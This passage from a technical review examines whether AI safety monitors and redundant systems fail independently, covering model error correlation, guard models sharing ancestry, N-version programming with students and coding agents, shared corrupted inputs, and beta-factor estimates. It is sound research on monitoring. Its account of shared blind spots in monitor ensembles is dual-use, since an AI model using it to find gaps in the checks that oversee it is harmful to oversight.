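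The two medians, 0.498 and −0.018, come from different measures, so the difference between them is not a fall in a single quantity. The item properties also come from the models' own answers, so a failure common to nearly all the models would count as difficulty, as in the ten-monitor example. The result suggests that a typical pair of models shares little beyond what the whole group shares, but it does not rule out a blind spot common to the whole group.

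The studies also make different allowances for difficulty:

| Study | Models | Allowance for difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349, 71 and 20 | None |
| Kuai and colleagues | 18 | Other models' error rate on each question, and their choice of wrong options |
| Tieman and Markou | 38 | Other models' choice of wrong answers, but not their error rate on each question |
| Zinner | 395 | Difficulty and discrimination of each item, fitted to the models' answers |

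Kim and colleagues' high agreement rates are therefore compatible with Zinner's near-zero median. The strong links that Kuai and colleagues found are also compatible with it, because a few pairs can be closely related even when the median is near zero. Only 4.18% of Zinner's possible pairs had enough data in common to be included, and the other pairs might give a different result. When Zinner gave 1,500 new items to ten models, a small positive dependence remained after adjustment (0.068, interval 0.039 to 0.093).

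The adjustment may also be inaccurate. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that researchers developed such methods for tests taken by people. AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items, and the models' abilities may form clusters.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more similar errors. The average difference was 7 percentage points, which a study with about 60,000 pairs can detect but which is much too small to sort individual models by company. The finding is therefore compatible with Zinner's result. Zinner grouped models by their failures and compared the groups with the companies that built them, and the match was 0.012 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Buying monitors from different companies may help a little on average, but it is weak evidence that a particular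 pair will miss different items.

### Guard models built from one another

Some guard models are fine-tuned from others, which relates them more closely than a common supplier does. Wen and colleagues built ThinkGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails, with explanations of each label written by larger language models. Aegis Guard was fine-tuned from the original Llama Guard. A developer who combined ThinkGuard, Aegis Guard and Llama Guard 3 would therefore have three models that share much of their ancestry.

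Guards with common ancestry do not necessarily miss the same items. ThinkGuard's F1 score on BeaverTails is 82.3, compared with 64.5 for Llama Guard 3, so the two must give different verdicts on many items. But Wen and colleagues report only separate scores for each guard, which do not show whether ThinkGuard catches the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 misses or mainly raises fewer false alarms.

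## Controlled experiments on independent development and shared inputs

Counts of shared errors among existing models can't isolate a cause, because the models differ in many ways at once. Researchers can come closer to isolating one by controlling how people or language models build the systems, or what information the systems receive. Few of these experiments involve monitors, but the same arithmetic applies to joint failures in any set of systems.

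### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from one specification, all the versions run together, and a majority vote picks the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for the part of an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told to work alone and not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

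Six of the versions never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If failures were independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above that prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. The excess was proportionally larger for three or more versions, which failed together on 704 inputs when independence predicts less than one.

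Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote of three randomly chosen versions fails on about 37 inputs per million on average. That is still 95% fewer than a single version, but more than 30 times the number expected if the versions failed independently.

All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so a quirk of teaching at one school can't explain them. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times, so a shared fault can cause few joint failures. The experiment shows that working separately was not enough to make the versions fail independently. Because all the programmers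 used the same specification, it can't show how much of the dependence came from that specification.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment's programming process was casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

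*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* appeared nearly five years after Knight and Leveson first presented the experiment. They pointed out that voting depends on whether versions fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults seem unrelated. The UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing for independence. Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which also rejected independence, even though it used a method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA result answers the main objection, that a better process would have given a different outcome. Knight and Leveson also stressed that they had never claimed that N-version programming does not work.

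Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems require.

### Language models as the programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It used the original specification and tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently.

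The excess is a factor of 3.7, compared with about ten in 1986, but this comparison is misleading because it counts an input on which two versions fail the same as one on which 18 fail. The published counts closely match a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three versions then fails on all 419 if it includes at least two of the 18, which gives an average of 131 failures per trio, the same average that Ron and colleagues report. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 versions failed at once.

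Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and across several agents. Voting reduced average failures by 66%, from 387 to 131 per million, compared with a 95% reduction for the students' programs.

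In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks, using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three prompt styles. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they simulated majority votes among the rest. They then divided the vote's improvement over its average member by the improvement that independent failures would have produced. The ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five, so voting produced less than half of the expected gain.

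The researchers chose the model, language and prompt for each program, so they could compare the effects of changing each one. When all the versions came from one model, only 0.27 of the gain remained with three versions and 0.24 with five. Mixing models raised both figures to 0.44. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts made almost no difference. Even so, no mixed set was more reliable than the best single model.

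The calculation assumes that, under independence, a program is equally likely to fail any of a problem's tests, so some of the lost gain reflects tests that were hard for every program. A program counted as successful only if it passed every test for a problem, so the 0.43 is not comparable with the 95% and 66% above, which are based on failures on individual inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs used the same flawed approach. Any measure calculated from failure patterns, including total correlation, detects a shared cause only to the extent that the cause makes systems fail on related inputs. If the cause makes different systems fail on different inputs, the systems can look more independent than their reasoning is.

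An experiment of this kind could also test monitors that check work by related models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes dividing a monitor's miss rate on flaws written by a particular model by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. A ratio above 1 would suggest a shared blind spot if the two sets of flaws were equally hard to find.

### Networks trained to fail separately

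In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tried to train independence directly into image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. Two networks that learned to read handwritten letters from the same data had an error correlation (phi) of 0.71. Using separate training data lowered it to 0.58, while changing the architecture or the starting weights had almost no effect.

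They then added a training penalty that discouraged each network from giving the same wrong answer as another. The table shows the results for groups of five.

| Training | Average phi | Average accuracy of one network | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each network separately | 0.67 | 91% | 4% |
| Together, moderate penalty | 0.53 | 88% | 3% |
| Together, strong penalty | 0.43 | 63% | 7% |

The strong penalty produced the lowest correlation but the most joint failures, because it made most of the individual networks much worse. A developer who chose the group with the lowest pairwise correlation would have chosen the worst group for the any-flag rule.

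Changing the input had a larger effect on correlation. When each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, their average phi was only 0.24 without any penalty. Each network was wrong on 18% to 30% of digits, but all five were wrong together on only 3%. This suggests that shared inputs may contribute to joint failure, but the digit and letter tasks differed, so how much they contribute is unclear.

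### The same corrupted input, or separate ones

In a September 2026 experiment, reported in *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner gave eight language model "routes" (each a particular model from a particular provider) tasks with a deliberate error in the input. The tasks included arithmetic, extracting information and calling software tools. In one condition, all eight routes received the same corrupted version of a task. In the other, each route's version was a separate random draw from the same pool. The errors were therefore equally severe on average, and the conditions differed only in whether the routes shared one corrupted version.

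Each route had to flag the error and supply an exact repair in a set format. The table covers the 1,677 tasks with complete results.

| | Separate draws | Same corruption | Change (95% interval, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% | +0.68 (−0.12 to 1.45) |
| All eight fail | 4.59% | 6.98% | +2.39 (0.95 to 3.82) |

Sharing the corruption barely changed the average but increased the number of tasks on which every route failed from 77 to 117.

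The study did not meet its own criterion for confirmation. Its main analysis weighted the tasks differently from the plan, and Zinner skipped a check required before data collection, which the study would have failed. Zinner also made the comparisons in the table after the main analysis, without adjusting for multiple comparisons. A route could fail the repair test and still give a correct final answer. The outcome most like a monitor's miss is failing to flag the error at all, and for that outcome the measured increase in dependence was small enough to be due to chance.

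Sharing the corruption raised the average failure rate little or not at all, but that average doesn't show whether the routes failed on the same tasks. Zinner's main measure, dependence inflation, captures this through the correlations between pairs of routes. It divides the variance of the share of routes that fail on a task by what that variance would be if no two routes' failures were correlated. If all k routes have the same failure rate, this equals 1 + (k − 1)r, the denominator of Kish's formula, where r is the average pairwise correlation. Dependence inflation was 12.9% higher with shared corruption, which corresponds to about 11% fewer effective votes.

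Total correlation would also have included any dependence that the pairwise measures leave out. But it doesn't show whether dependence makes joint misses more or less common, so the rate at which all eight miss together would still have been necessary.

The reported rates put lower limits on two of these quantities. For a given average, the product of eight failure rates is highest when all eight are equal, so if the routes failed independently, all eight would fail on at most 1.5% of tasks with separate draws and 1.7% with shared corruption. The joint-failure ratio is therefore at least 3.0 with separate draws and 4.2 with shared corruption. By the inequality derived earlier, total correlation is at least 0.03 bits with separate draws and 0.07 bits with shared corruption. Because these are only lower limits, they don't establish that total correlation rose. Calculating it exactly, or phi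 for each pair, requires a record of which routes failed on each task.

### Separate evidence in a simulation

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulates three AI reviewers that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a database, when one source of evidence is corrupt. An action goes ahead if at least two reviewers approve it.

| Reviewers | Evidence | Unsafe actions approved |
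|---|---|---|
| Same model | Shared | 97.3% |
| Different models | Shared | 96.8% |
| Same model | Separate | 6.7% |
| Different models | Separate | 6.7% |

Changing the model labels barely reduced unsafe approvals, while separating the evidence cut them by a factor of about 14. But the reviewers were random-number generators, not language models, and each erred independently with a probability of roughly 90% when given corrupt evidence. The comparison also left out faults shared within a model family, so using different models could do little to help.

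A simulation can show what follows from its assumptions and reveal mistakes in the code or algebra, but it can't show how often real models accept corrupt evidence or whether different models would detect different signs of corruption. He and Yu describe the simulation as a check of the programmed mechanism. They also published a 120-task benchmark for testing real models, but no results from it.

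The factor of 14 also overstates the improvement a developer should expect, even if the assumptions are right. With separate evidence, only one of the three reviewers sees the corrupt source, so the average reviewer makes far fewer errors. Zinner's design avoids this difference by corrupting every route's input in both conditions. In practice, three sources also create three chances for corruption. If each source is corrupt 1% of the time, reviewers approve about 0.97% of unsafe actions because of corrupt evidence when they share one source and about 0.22% when they use three separate sources, roughly a fourfold improvement.

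### Using a beta factor

Reliability engineers use the beta factor, β (the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause), to apply measurements from one system to another. If each component has a low failure rate p, the probability that all m components fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵐ.

The common-cause term, βp, does not shrink as m grows. Gottschalk and colleagues derive nearly the same formula for two networks, with phi in place of β. They point out that even a correlation of 0.01, far below anything they measured, would limit the benefit of a second network to about a hundredfold.

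Suppose a developer has measured a β of 0.2 for three monitors that each miss 5% of harmful items, as in panel A. If better training lowers each miss rate to 2%, the formula predicts a joint-miss rate of about 0.4%. That prediction holds only if training removes shared and independent misses in the same proportion. If it removes only independent misses, the joint-miss rate stays at 1% and β rises to 0.5. The developer therefore needs to measure β again after the change.

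Knight and Leveson's data show that estimating β from pairs of versions can give wrong predictions for three versions. On average, a single version failed on 702 inputs per million and two versions both failed on 13, so β is about 0.018. The table compares the resulting predictions for three versions with averages calculated from the experiment's counts.

| Failures per million inputs | Beta-factor prediction | Actual average |
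|---|---|---|
| All three versions fail | 13 | 1.1 |
| Majority vote fails | 14 | 37 |

The beta factor assumes that when two versions fail together, the third fails too. In the experiment, different pairs mostly failed together on different inputs, so all three versions rarely failed together, but a majority failed more often than predicted. A developer can avoid this error by calculating β from the joint-miss rate of the whole set of monitors.
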